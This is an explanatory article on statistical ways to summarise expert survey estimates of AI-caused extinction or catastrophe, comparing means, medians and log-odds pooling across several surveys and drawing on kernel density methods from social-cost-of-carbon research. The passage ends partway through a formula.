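# Reporting the full distribution of expert estimates of AI catastrophe

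## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe and how to summarise them

Surveys of experts are one of the main sources of estimates of the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. Researchers ask specialists for the probability of a very bad outcome, usually human extinction or something comparable, and the answers range from far below one in a million to near certainty. People in the field informally call this probability p(doom). Every answer is a judgement, because AI has never caused an extinction and there are no past cases to count. Whoever publishes the results has to summarise hundreds of very different judgements in a form readers can use.

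In October 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of these researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

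Both figures are correct, and both are cited as what AI researchers think. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace calls the 5% median the headline result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead gives a mean of 14.4%, from a version of the question with a hundred-year limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) quotes both the median and the mean. The science-news site IFLScience reported the 5% median as the mean. As a result, some readers conclude that AI researchers put the risk at one in twenty, and others at about one in six.

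### Fixing the event

Each respondent gives a point estimate, a single number such as 5%, for an event described in the survey. "Doom" has no settled meaning, so someone who says 2% and someone who says 20% may be estimating different events rather than disagreeing about the same one.

Extinction looks like the clearest case. In the strict biological sense set out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it means that no living human remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would not meet that definition, and the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily meet it either. But the threshold varies, and the organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction. They also asked about "catastrophe", defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median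 domain expert in that tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, from any cause, by 2100.

Many researchers ask about existential catastrophe, a broader category that means roughly the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects equating this with human extinction, partly because humanity will inevitably die out at some point. Another case is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control over their future. Grace's question covered both that outcome and extinction, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents the 14.4% as an extinction risk.

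An estimate's time frame can also easily be dropped or changed when it is reported. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave no time frame. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the decade correctly but then restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". That is a much stronger claim, because if the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would amount to only about 4% over the four years or so to 2030.

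Finally, the condition has to be specified, because a person can give different estimates with and without it while holding the same view of AI. Kestin and Soares told their respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of that, and puts the risk at 20% if it happens and 4% if it does not. This person should answer 20% to Kestin and Soares's question and 12% to the same question without the assumption.

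An event is at least as probable as any narrower event it contains, which gives a partial check on answers to different questions. Grace uses this rule to infer that a 5% risk within a hundred years implies at least a 5% risk over all time. One person's answers must follow the rule to be consistent, but answers from separate groups may not. When Grace and her colleagues asked other researchers a narrower question, only about catastrophes that come from humans' inability to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%.

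### A panel of ten

An invented example shows how much the summaries can differ even when every expert is asked about the same event. Ten experts each estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The table lists their answers as probabilities, odds and log-odds.

| Estimate | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 | −6.00 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
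| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 3% | 3 to 97 | −1.51 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.28 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | −0.37 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +0.95 |

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here the sum is 139.6 percentage points, so the mean is 14.0%. Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. Each estimate gets a weight, the weights add up to one, and the pooled probability is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ. The ordinary mean is the linear pool with equal weights.

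The median is the middle value when the estimates are sorted. If the number of estimates is even, the median is conventionally the midpoint of the middle two. For this panel, the middle two are 1% and 3%, so the median is 2%.

The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

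Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. They run from minus infinity to plus infinity, with zero at a probability of 50%, and in base 10 each step of one unit multiplies the odds by ten. To pool the panel, one averages the ten log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. That is the same as multiplying the odds together and taking the nth root:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

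The ten log-odds average −2.045. Ten to that power is 0.0090, or odds of about 1 to 111, and the pooled probability is 0.9%.

Pooling the estimates as odds ensures that the chances of extinction and no extinction add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the ten probabilities of extinction is 0.68%, and that of the ten probabilities of *no* extinction is 75.1%, for a total of only about 76%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 0.9% chance of extinction and a 99.1% chance of no extinction.

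The same ten experts' estimates can be summarised as a 14.0%, 2% or 0.9% risk of extinction. All three figures are calculated correctly, though the highest is more than fifteen times the lowest. The arithmetic mean is 14.0%, which is the chance of extinction for someone who adopts the view of one expert picked at random, before they know which expert it is. The median is 2%, with five experts above it and five below. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.9%. This is the balance point when distance is measured by the ratio between odds, so the gap between one in a million and one in ten thousand counts as much as the gap between one in a thousand and roughly one in eleven.

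If the most worried expert changes their answer from 90% to 50%, the mean drops from 14.0% to 10.0%, while the geometric mean of odds drops only from 0.9% to 0.7%. If instead the least worried expert goes from 0.0001% to 0.01%, the mean rises by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but the geometric mean of odds rises to 1.4%. The median stays at 2% in both cases. An answer of exactly 0% is a particular problem for the geometric mean of odds, because its odds are zero, which makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other nine experts answer.

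### Densities, skew and heavy tails

The alternative to picking one of these numbers is to show the whole distribution as a density. A density is a curve whose area over any range gives the share of weight in that range. The total area is one, so an area of 0.3 between 1% and 5% means that 30% of the weight is on estimates in that range. The curve's height at a point is not a probability, and it can exceed one where many estimates fall in a narrow range.

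A distribution is skewed when one side stretches further than the other. The mean usually shifts towards the long side, while the median moves much less. For example, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a 2012–13 survey that asked for the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could not name a year in the past, but they could enter any year up to 5000. Estimates of a small probability have a similar shape because zero is close on one side and 100% is far away on the other.

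The direction of skew also depends on the scale. The panel's answers are skewed to the right when expressed as probabilities, with eight of the ten below the mean. They are skewed to the left when expressed as log-odds, with a tail that extends to the expert who answered one in a million. This is why the mean of the probabilities is above the median and the geometric mean of odds is below it.

A heavy tail thins so slowly that rare extreme values can dominate the mean or make it infinite. The standard example is a quantity that exceeds x with probability x^(−α), for every x above 1. When α is greater than 1, the mean is α / (α − 1), which is 2 for α = 2 and 11 for α = 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the sample average never settles on a value as the sample grows. A mean of probabilities cannot be infinite, because no probability exceeds 1, but a few large values can still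 dominate it. The expert at 90% alone supplies 9.0 of the 14.0 percentage points in the panel's mean.

### Disagreement between experts and doubt within them

The spread of the panel's answers measures how much the experts' point estimates differ from one another (between-expert spread). It is easy to confuse with how unsure each expert is of their own estimate (within-expert uncertainty).

Two other hypothetical panels of ten experts both have a mean estimate of 5%. In the first, all members answer 5%, but each would admit if pressed that anything from 0.1% to 30% seems defensible. In the second, five members answer 0.1% and five answer 9.9%, and all are sure of their figures. A density plot of the point estimates would show a single narrow spike for the first panel, which looks like firm knowledge, and two separate humps for the second. Neither plot would show how unsure the members are,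 because nobody asked them.

Uncertainty about a probability often doesn't matter for a single bet. An expert who gives equal weight to 1% and 9% should bet as if the chance were 5%. But new evidence may change that expert's estimate a lot, while it may hardly change the estimate of an expert who has good grounds for exactly 5%.

Some surveys also ask respondents how confident they are in their estimates. Kestin and Soares asked people at a Harvard talk for a probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, and for their confidence in that answer on a five-point scale. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and it rose even among people whose probability had not changed. Most of the respondents were not experts, and a five-point scale is a crude measure, but the result shows that confidence can change when the point estimate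 does not.

Questions about timing yield more information per person than the question about extinction. In Grace's surveys, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves across people. The extinction question produces only one number per person, so there is no individual curve to fit.

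Sampling error is different from disagreement among respondents. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of researchers answering the undated extinction question rose from 149 to 1,321. The standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, fell from about 1.8 percentage points to 0.6, while the standard deviation barely changed, from 22.1 points to 23. Grace and colleagues likewise warn that the confidence interval for their timing forecasts narrowed because the sample was larger, not because respondents agreed more. A narrow error bar around the mean of 16.2% shows that the average answer has been estimated precisely, but researchers can still disagree as much as before.

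### Four positions on what to report

Some analysts would publish the density, as economists have done with estimates of the social cost of carbon (the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide), so that readers can see where the answers cluster. Others prefer the mean, because anyone weighing a possible loss against the cost of preventing it needs a probability to multiply the loss by. Supporters of the median or the geometric mean of odds object that one or two very high answers can determine the mean. Still others would not give a single probability at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) wants experts to state separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which is about when human-level AI will arrive, advises planners to use forecasts to structure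 scenarios and not as point estimates. Shendruk calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that pooling many of them produces one more baseless number.

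## What surveys from 2022 to 2026 show about the spread

How much any of these summaries leaves out depends on how real answers are spread. Between 2022 and 2026, several research groups collected answers from different kinds of people about different events. Some published little more than a median, and others released every answer.

### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The tournament counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction. Its 169 forecasters were a mix of specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. They wrote down their reasons, debated them in teams and could win prizes for good arguments. The last forecasts came in on 31 October, before the release of ChatGPT.

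The median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters and 3% among the 29 AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that accuracy on 38 near-term questions does not distinguish superforecasters from experts.

The two medians differ by a factor of eight, which is small compared with the disagreement within each group. In the individual answers the institute released, the highest superforecaster estimate is about 100 billion times the lowest. That is a range of eleven orders of magnitude, or eleven steps on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the estimate by ten. Nearly all of this range is invisible on an ordinary percentage chart, because half the superforecasters gave estimates between 0% and 0.38%, where one in a thousand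 and one in a billion look the same.

Seven of the experts and superforecasters answered exactly 0%, and the eleven steps exclude them because zero has no logarithm. Some of the seven may have thought extinction by AI was impossible, and others may have rounded down a very small number. Anyone plotting the answers on a logarithmic scale has to drop the zeros or place them at an invented value, such as one in a quadrillion.

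The full range also depends on the two most extreme respondents. With experts and superforecasters combined, the answers run from about one in a million to 37% after excluding zeros and then the lowest and highest 5% of the rest. The highest remaining answer is still about 390,000 times the lowest, but the range now spans five and a half factors of ten instead of eleven.

The AI experts' estimates were somewhat closer together. Two experts gave far lower estimates than the rest, and the other 27 estimates were spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty. Estimates from fifteen specialists in existential risk generally differed by only one or two orders of magnitude. On extinction by nuclear war, the superforecasters' answers clustered around one in a thousand, though one person answered one in a trillion.

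In relative terms, estimates for the near future were further apart. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' estimates covered about ten orders of magnitude, and their median of 0.02% was 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. The ratio between the medians was about 37 for 2050 and eight for 2100. In percentage points, however, the gap between the medians grew from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. A close deadline pushes most people's estimates towards zero, where a tiny difference in percentage points can be a large ratio.

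### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2023 the AI Impacts team asked researchers about extinction or permanent disempowerment using three wordings, and showed each respondent only one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives figures for all three and for the two wordings the team had already used in 2022. The last column of the table gives the distance, in percentage points, between the lower quartile (a quarter of the answers fall below it) and the upper quartile (a quarter fall above it).

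| Wording | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances, no date | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 |
| Caused by future AI advances, no date | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 |
| Caused by human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 |
| Caused by human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 |
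| Caused by future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 |

These figures show that the answers are skewed toward high values on the percentage scale. Since no answer can be below 0%, a symmetric distribution with a mean of 16.2% would have to lie between 0% and 32.4%, so its standard deviation could not exceed 16.2 points. The actual standard deviation is 23 points, which requires a tail of much higher answers. The quartiles also show this skew. For the undated wording, the middle half of the answers spans 19 points and contains the median of 5%, so the lower quartile is between 0% and 5% and the upper quartile is between 19% and 24%.

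Nearly all the respondents also answered a broader question, for which they were to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The 2,704 people who answered gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 38% of them gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave at least a 25% chance. On the direct questions about extinction, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

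Three questions with the same median of 5% had means of 9%, 14.4% and 16.2%. Someone who saw only the medians would conclude that the wording made no difference. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was also lower than for extinction, though it should be at least as high because extremely bad outcomes should include extinction. The question format may explain this, since respondents who have to make several outcomes add up to 100% have less room for a high answer on any one of them.

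The mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 14% in 2022 and fell by about a third within a year, while the median did not change. Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and its blog had no results in January 2026.

### Newer surveys

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The question did not name AI as the cause. The mean was 34.1%, the median 25% and the standard deviation 24.2 points. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

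The respondents had chosen to work on existential risk, so their high estimates are not surprising. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but a second cluster started at 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The mean falls between the two clusters. Different interpretations of the word "disempowerment" may explain some of the gap. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

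The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a much broader group. Every month it polls computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

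The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians without either assumption. It also reports forecasts that four leading AI models made in September 2026 on a similar question. The next table compares these medians with those from the 2022 tournament.

| Group | Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
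| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | Death of over 10% of people | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, no assumption | Death of over 10% of people | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of people | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | Death of over 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The tournament's figures are lower partly because extinction is a much narrower event. Its superforecasters gave a median chance of 2.13% that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, more than five times their median for extinction. Even the order of the groups can change when the event is milder. In LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%.

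The Forecasting Research Institute describes the move from slow to rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Combining the two sets of medians by weighting each scenario by its probability has two problems. First, the panel's best-known number for rapid progress, 23%, is the share of panellists that the average expert expected to say, in 2030, that the world looked most like the rapid scenario, not the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its launch report originally presented this number as a plain probability, and the institute changed the wording after criticism. Second, each expert's overall probability is a weighted average of that expert's answers for the different scenarios, but the panel's medians need not combine in this way.

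The four AI models' estimates for 2050 were closer together, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, a factor of five. The models are probably a poor substitute for four independent experts, because they were trained on much of the same text.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That death threshold is about 800 times lower than LEAP's.

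Assuming that existing practices continue, the experts gave an average probability of 21.5% to catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% to catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These figures cannot be added to get an overall probability of catastrophe, because the categories overlap and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

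The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, again reflects sampling error, not the range of expert opinion. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the interval implies a standard deviation of very roughly 14 to 31 points, in line with the AI Impacts surveys. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

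The 100 points capture an expert's uncertainty about how severe the harm will be, but not their uncertainty about how many points to put on "catastrophic", which is still a point estimate. There is less evidence of that second kind of uncertainty. Samotsvety (2024), a small group of forecasters, published six estimates of the chance that AI causes more than a million deaths in a single year within ten years: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. One forecaster said their estimate swung between 0.2% and 20%, and wondered about using the geometric mean, 2%. That range spans a factor of 100, while the six published estimates differ by at most a factor of 40.

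On the questions in LEAP's launch report, each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each make up about half of the total variation. If the same is true of questions about AI catastrophe, a density plot of point estimates shows only the disagreement, which is about half of the variation.

### Which way the long tail points

On the percentage scale, the human surveys generally have a long tail of high estimates. The mean is above the median for every AI Impacts wording, at the Summit, and among the six Samotsvety forecasters (mean 17.3%, median 13%). The main reason is again that estimates can't go below 0%. In the tournament, for example, the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so no answer could be more than 0.38 percentage points below it.

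On a logarithmic scale, the long tail often points down. The superforecasters are the clearest case. Even an answer of 100% would be only 2.4 steps above their median, so at least 8.6 of the eleven steps between their highest and lowest answers lie below it. The Samotsvety answers also lean this way, with a geometric mean of odds of 9.7%, below the median of 13%. (The group labels its 9.7% a geometric mean of probabilities, but for these six answers that would be 8.7%.)

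Part of this depends on whether one uses the logarithm of the probability or the log-odds. The logarithm of a probability has an upper limit at 100% but no lower limit as the probability approaches zero, so low estimates can spread further than high ones. Log-odds have no limit in either direction, so in principle people almost certain of extinction could balance those almost certain of survival. But to balance the lowest superforecaster's estimate, somebody would have had to answer more than 99.9999%.

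The Summit is an exception. In base-10 log-odds, its lower quartile is 0.31 below the median and its upper quartile is 0.48 above it. The lowest answer is 0.80 below the median and the highest is 1.76 above it. The longer tail is on the high side on both scales because nobody answered less than 5%.

The published figures for AI researchers don't show whether their estimates are strongly skewed in log-odds. If the lower quartile for the undated wording was 1%, the upper quartile was 20%. In log-odds, the quartiles would then be almost equally far from the median, at 0.72 below and 0.68 above. Any strong skew would have to come from answers outside the middle half.

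A downward tail appears only if some respondents think the risk is tiny and the answer format lets them say how tiny. Kestin and Soares gave their Harvard audience seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%". For the numerical analysis, they counted everyone in that range as 2.5%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert from the tournament would both have been in it, along with the superforecaster whose estimate was no more than one in 100 billion. The Delphi format has a similar limitation if experts use whole points, because they have no option between 0% and 1%.

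Some disagreements look more like two groups than one group with a tail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts worked together on their disagreements about AI risk. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The midpoint is about 10% on the percentage scale and 1.7% in log-odds, and neither number represents either side's view. The organisers chose participants who disagreed, so the project cannot show how common such a split is among experts.

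### Which answers are available for a density

Drawing a density requires the individual answers, or at least counts of answers in narrow ranges. The tournament's answers are public, including the zeros. Saeri and colleagues have posted all their data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so anyone can plot how many points the experts put on "catastrophic" for each risk. The six Samotsvety answers are also public, but they are too few to show much of a shape. The Summit's published quartiles, extremes and chart of the answers are enough for a rough histogram.

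In December 2024, AI Impacts released the code for a new analysis of the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Estimating a density curve requires the individual responses, because many different curves would match the medians, means and standard deviations in the original paper.

The most recent expert data has the largest gap. The published summary of LEAP's ninth wave gives medians for the catastrophe question but no quartiles, and the institute planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI. A median of 5% by 2100 could come from a panel that nearly agrees or from one whose answers vary as widely as the superforecasters' did in 2022.

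## The case for densities: the social cost of carbon

Economists' estimates of the social cost of carbon have been similarly scattered since the 1980s. The figure is the present value of all future harm from emitting one extra tonne of carbon. Governments use it to set carbon taxes and to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. Most of the harm lies decades or centuries ahead, so nobody can observe it. Researchers instead use models that estimate the warming from emissions, the economic damage from that warming, and the present value of that damage.

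The economist Richard Tol of the University of Sussex has collected published estimates for two decades. Tol (2022), in *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time*, counted 5,905 of them in 207 papers. They run from about −$1,000 to $107,260,751 per tonne of carbon. (Other authors use tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide equals $367 per tonne of carbon.)

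Much of the range comes from the pure rate of time preference, the annual rate at which a model discounts future welfare simply because it is in the future. At 3% a year, harm a century from now counts for about 5% as much as harm today. At 1% it counts for 37%, and at 0% it counts in full. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (Tol, 2024) found, in a regression on the published estimates, that each extra percentage point on this rate is associated with a cost about $112 lower per tonne of carbon. Studies in which warming slows economic growth, rather than only reducing the level of output, report costs about $265 higher.

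Negative estimates come from models that also count benefits of warming. One of them, FUND, includes savings on winter heating, fewer deaths from cold and the fertilising effect of carbon dioxide on plants (Anthoff and Tol, 2021, *Testing the Dismal Theorem*). The highest estimates make no sense as prices. A tax above $7,609 per tonne of carbon would have raised more than the world's income in 2010. Of the 282 estimates above that level, 232 come from a single paper.

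### Estimates as uncertain votes

Tol (2020), in *Kernel density decomposition with an application to the social cost of carbon*, starts from the standard formula for a kernel density estimate:

f(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the estimates, K is the kernel (a small curve with an area of one) and h is the bandwidth. The formula places a copy of the kernel on every estimate, scales each copy to an area of 1/n and adds their heights at every x. The total area is one, so the result is a density.

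Suppose there are only three estimates, $20, $60 and $400, and the kernel is a Normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of $30. At $40, the curves centered on $20 and $60 overlap, and the curve centered on $400 adds almost nothing. The density there is 0.0071 per dollar, so a one-dollar interval around $40 holds about 0.7% of the weight.

Statisticians normally use this formula to learn about a population from a random sample. Tol has nearly every published estimate, and he reads the density as a count of votes. Each kernel is one paper's vote for a carbon price, spread over a range because its authors are unsure.

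A tally adds densities, whereas Bayesian updating multiplies them. If one expert votes for $100 and another for $500, each with a standard deviation of $50, adding their curves gives two separate humps. Multiplying them gives one narrow peak at $300, a value that both experts consider almost impossible. Tol adds the curves, partly because many of the estimates are incompatible with one another.

A tally also counts a repeated estimate as another vote. Tol accepts this on the grounds that repetition raises confidence in a figure, but it can create a misleading peak. *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* (Tol, 2024) lists 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. Their histogram has its main peak between $50 and $75 per tonne of carbon and a second peak between $900 and $925. The second peak comes from a single 2022 estimate that other papers repeat. A reader who assumed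 the estimates were independent would mistake it for a second school of thought.

In *Trends and biases*, Tol also found that a single co-author network linked 116 of 332 researchers who had estimated the social cost of carbon. He concluded that publication and citation bias had raised the published figures, although he found little consistent gatekeeping when he compared journals and countries.

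### Choosing the kernel

The conventional choice is a Normal kernel with a bandwidth from Silverman's rule, which is 1.06 times the standard deviation divided by the fifth root of the number of estimates. A Normal kernel is symmetric, so it places some of the density for estimates near zero below zero. In the three-estimate example, 9% of the density is below zero, although none of the estimates are. In Tol's 2022 data, 19% of the density is below zero, but only 1.5% of the estimates are. A larger bandwidth thickens the right tail, as Tol wants, but puts a third of the density below zero.

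He also tried transforming the estimates with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large values but is also defined for negative ones. The transformation almost emptied the left tail and put far too much weight in the right tail.

His final choice is a pair of skewed kernels. Papers that allow for benefits from warming get a Gumbel kernel, which has a long right tail but can extend below zero:

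K(x) = (1/β) × exp(−(x − μ)/β − exp(−(x − μ)/β))

Papers whose models exclude benefits get a Weibull kernel, which covers only positive values:

K(x) = (κ/λ) × (x/λ)^(κ−1) × exp(−(x/λ)^κ)

The 2022 preprint omits the minus sign inside the Weibull's exponential, so the curve as printed rises without limit and cannot be a density. The preprint also misprints the formula for the position of the peak, which should be λ × ((κ − 1)/κ)^(1/κ) for κ above 1. With κ = 2 and λ = 100, the peak is at 71, but the printed formula gives 122.

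A skewed curve has no obvious centre, so Tol has to choose which point to align with the estimate. He uses the mode, or peak, because a vote should be strongest at the value the voter chose. The table shows how some of these choices change the results from the same data.

| Kernel | Mean, $ per tonne of carbon | Share below zero | Share above $1,186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, Silverman bandwidth | 179 | 18.8% | 2.3% |
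| Normal, bandwidth equal to the standard deviation | 225 | 33.7% | 3.0% |
| Normal on transformed data, Silverman bandwidth | 1,083 | 0.05% | 28.5% |
| Gumbel and Weibull | 509 | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| None (the estimates themselves) | 179 | 1.5% | 2.3% |

A symmetric kernel should leave the mean at $179, so the $225 probably comes from adding up the curve over a limited range. The first kernel in the table matches the histogram best, but Tol accepts a worse match because he considers a large chance of a negative cost implausible.

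His preferred density has a mean of $509, nearly three times the mean of the estimates. The kernels add all of the extra $330. The mean of a Gumbel curve is 0.45 standard deviations above its peak. If each kernel has the same standard deviation as the data, $382, the mean of a Gumbel kernel is about $170 above the estimate where it peaks. For a Weibull kernel that peaks just above zero, the gap is almost the full $382.

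Some skew is reasonable because warming could more easily turn out much worse than expected than much better, so a paper's most likely value may well be below its expected value. But some papers already report an expected value, and treating that value as the mode of a skewed kernel counts the skew twice.

The width is harder to defend, because nobody asked the authors how unsure they were. Tol in effect reuses the spread between estimates as the uncertainty within each one. That doubles the variance, which should raise the standard deviation from $382 to about $540, close to the density's actual $560. Tol therefore assumes that about half the variance comes from the authors' own uncertainty. LEAP measured a similar split in its panel's answers to the launch questions about AI.

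### Weights and limits

One paper in the 2022 data reports 1,229 variants of its estimate. To keep it from dominating the distribution, Tol gives each paper a total weight of one and, within a paper, gives more weight to the estimates its authors favour. He then weights papers by quality, with a point for each of five features: peer review, a proper emissions scenario, a calculation of the damage from a marginal tonne, vulnerability that changes with economic development, and new estimates of the total damage. Each step of the weighting makes the right tail thinner.

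Limits on extreme estimates matter more than any of these weights. In an unweighted mean of 5,905 estimates, a single estimate of $107 million adds about $18,000. It also raises the standard deviation to at least $1.4 million, so Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth of more than $250,000. Kernels that wide make the curve almost flat across the range where nearly all the estimates lie.

Tol therefore excludes every estimate above $7,609, the level at which a carbon tax would take all income. He also reduces the weight of estimates above $1,141, the level at which the tax alone would pay for a government of average size. The weight falls linearly between the two limits, so an estimate of $4,375 gets half weight. Winsorizing, a common alternative that here replaced the extreme values with a figure just under the upper limit, still left the density almost flat.

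An income limit is reasonable for a price, because nobody can pay more than they have. But it excludes estimates just because they are high, however good the model behind them. Tol resampled the estimates to test how stable the curve was, and found that its general shape was clear but the weight of the tail relative to the centre was unclear.

### Splitting the curve into groups

A density of all the estimates does not show which assumptions produce the tail. Kernel density decomposition does, by dividing the curve into layers. If group j contains mⱼ estimates, its own density is

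fⱼ(x) = (1 / mⱼh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h), with the sum over group j only.

Multiply each group's density by the group's share of the estimates, mⱼ/n, and add the results. The mⱼ cancels:

Σⱼ (mⱼ/n) × fⱼ(x) = (1 / nh) × Σⱼ Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h) = f(x)

The double sum covers every estimate once, so the layers add up to the original density. In the three-estimate example, the group with $20 and $60 has 13.8% of its density below zero, and the group with $400 has none. The first group has two thirds of the estimates, so 9.2% of the whole density is below zero. The proof requires the same kernel and bandwidth for every group. With separate bandwidths, the layers add up to a different density.

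To test whether the groups differ, Tol divides the whole density into quintiles, five bins of equal area. If a group has the same distribution as the whole, a fifth of its area falls in each bin. For example, papers from 1982 to 1995 have 7.7% of the weight in the 2022 data, so they should contribute 1.54 percentage points to each quintile. They actually contribute 0.78 points to the lowest quintile and 3.03 to the highest.

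Pearson's test for equal proportions combines these differences. Let p be the number of bins, wⱼ the weight of group j and sⱼₖ the area that group j contributes to bin k. Then

χ² = n × Σₖ Σⱼ (sⱼₖ − wⱼ/p)² / (wⱼ/p)

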